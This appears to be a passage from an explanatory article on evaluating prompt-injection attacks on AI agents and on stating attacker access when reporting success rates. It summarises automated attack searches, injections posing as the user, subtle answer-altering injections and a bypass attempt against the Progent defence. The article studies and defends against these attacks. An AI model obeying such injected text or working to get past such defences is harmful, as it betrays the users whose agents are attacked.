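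Kurakin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, kept the target's weights and usually its reasoning hidden but gave the attacker far more help with the search. Sixteen agents, working in teams of two, had up to 20 attempts each, for a total of 320. Each attempt received a partial-credit score, with 0.4 for calling the right tool and the rest for correct arguments. The agents could read the best drafts from every team, and each team started with a strategy from earlier attacks on an older Gemini model. The search succeeded in 13% of scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget.

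The same paper cites Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The two results are compatible because the contest attacks were old and had been written against other models, which makes them much easier to resist than a new search for attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with Google's external defences switched on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker, they broke six of 80 AgentDojo cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. Without those defences, the same attacker had a success rate of about 89% against the same model, but with 150 queries and harmless goals, so the difference doesn't show how much the defences contributed.

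OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as highly robust. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less practice with attacks that involve images or several turns of conversation, so OpenAI's claim is less certain for those. Willison quotes a count of 720 failed attempts against Anthropic's models, but readers can't tell from that count alone whether the attacker could revise a failed draft.

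Reflection tested Beam with an injected message that posed as the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. The attack succeeded 3.1% of the time on a benchmark based on AgentDojo and 3.6% on another. Reflection then added a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool results as data, and the success rates fell to 0.3% and 0%. The injection was the same with and without the policy, so Reflection didn't test attempts to get round the policy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* prints the policy in full, where any attacker can read it, and warns that these results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

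For a harder test, Reflection hired Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI systems. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned from strategies that included real attacks from those contests, and could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. The injection tests used 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. Each run contained a place where an outsider could realistically plant text of any length, and Gray Swan replayed the run on Beam from that point. An attack succeeded if it achieved the attacker's goal in the agent's next turn.

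Gray Swan measured both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The second can be far higher than the first. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 200 attempts would break a scenario 87% of the time. According to the report, attempts rarely succeeded in four categories, including injections and cyber tasks, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

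The report also cautions that a model can behave oddly when it takes over a run recorded with a different model. It adds that Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so the attacker may be better at finding Claude's weaknesses than Beam's. Beam could then look safer than Claude even if the two were equally easy to fool.

The limit of 200 attempts is also less realistic for Beam than for a closed model. Reflection publishes Beam's weights, so an attacker can run as many private tests as they can pay for.

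### What a "black-box" label leaves out

*On Task, Off Track*, from October 2026, calls its setting black-box because the program that writes the injections can't see the target's weights, gradients or internal activations. But that program does see the user's request and an accepted answer. This matters because the benchmark tests whether an injection can change one detail of a good answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for a public announcement based on notes for a workshop at 10 a.m., and the injection gets the assistant to announce 11 a.m. instead. A real attacker with access to the notes might guess that somebody would ask for an announcement, but wouldn't have the finished answer to work from.

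Attacks of this kind were much more effective than unrelated demands. With three attempts per case on language tasks, Meta-SecAlign-70B followed unrelated demands 3.2% of the time, but gave an attacker's slightly wrong answer 36.7% of the time and made harmful additions to a good answer 18.4% of the time. This result is a useful warning about models that have learned to reject only obvious attacks, but it doesn't estimate what an attacker who hasn't seen the request could do.

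The attacker in this benchmark was also weak because he couldn't learn from failure. The researchers fixed the injections before testing and used the same ones on every model. An attacker with an ordinary customer account would know less about the victim's task but could revise his injections. The label "black-box" covers both attackers, and it would also cover SAVOR's, who saw the user's request but had only one attempt.

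Tests of a defence called Progent show how to limit a claim to what was tested. Progent checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules outside the model, so an injection that fools the model may still fail. In June 2026, researchers published an independent test of Progent on AgentDojo, using the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an attack by hand to get round the rules, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

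An attacker who knows about Progent can still send the original injection, so his best success rate is at least the 4.2% that it achieved, apart from random variation. The 2.6% therefore shows only that one handwritten attempt to adapt didn't help, not that adapting to Progent makes an attack weaker. The researchers describe their result as a small test with one template on a weak model, and note that they didn't try a gradient search. One template also doesn't show what a query search with hundreds of drafts would find.

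### What a result should state

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the evaluation states five things:

- **Preparation access:** what the attacker could run or query while writing the injection, including practice on other cases.
- **Task knowledge:** what he knew about the user's request, tools and data.
- **Defence knowledge:** what he knew about the filters, rules and training he had to get past.
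- **Feedback:** what he saw after each attempt.
- **Attempts:** how many he had, and whether one success was enough.

Practice on other cases belongs in the first field because it can greatly change the result. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash using Gemini 4 Argon and a fixed set of strategies, they broke 66% of scenarios within 150 queries. When they started with no strategies but carried over what was learned from one scenario to the next, they broke 95%. Evaluators should also name the attacker's model. With its reasoning hidden, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three weaker Gemini models within 150 queries, so a developer who had tested only with those models would have reported a perfect score.

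The next table fills in the five fields for the email assistant from the first example, with three different attackers. The results in the last row are invented.

| Field | Stranger with a frozen email | Customer with an account | Developer's own testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation access | Shadow agent on an open-weight model | Queries to the real assistant | Queries, hidden reasoning, token probabilities and weights |
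| Task knowledge | Knows only that the target handles email | Guesses that users will ask for a summary | Exact request and full tool descriptions |
| Defence knowledge | None | Knows that a filter exists | Filter's code and rules, but not random values for the session |
| Feedback | None from the real assistant | Visible reply after each draft | Reply, tool calls, reasoning and filter score |
| Attempts | One email to each of 500 test mailboxes | 200 drafts, then the best one to each of 500 new mailboxes | 1,000 drafts for each of 100 cases, with one success enough |
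| Result | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

The operator could use the 0.4% to forecast incidents from strangers who prepare in the same way, and the 6% for attackers who practise on an account first. He can conclude from the 45% that his defence still has many weaknesses, and he can study the attacks that worked, but the 45% isn't the chance that the next malicious email will succeed.

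He also couldn't attribute the difference between 6% and 45% to the weights, because the developer's testers knew more about the task, saw more after each draft and needed only one success in 1,000. To find out what the weights add, he would have to repeat the developer's test without them and change nothing else.
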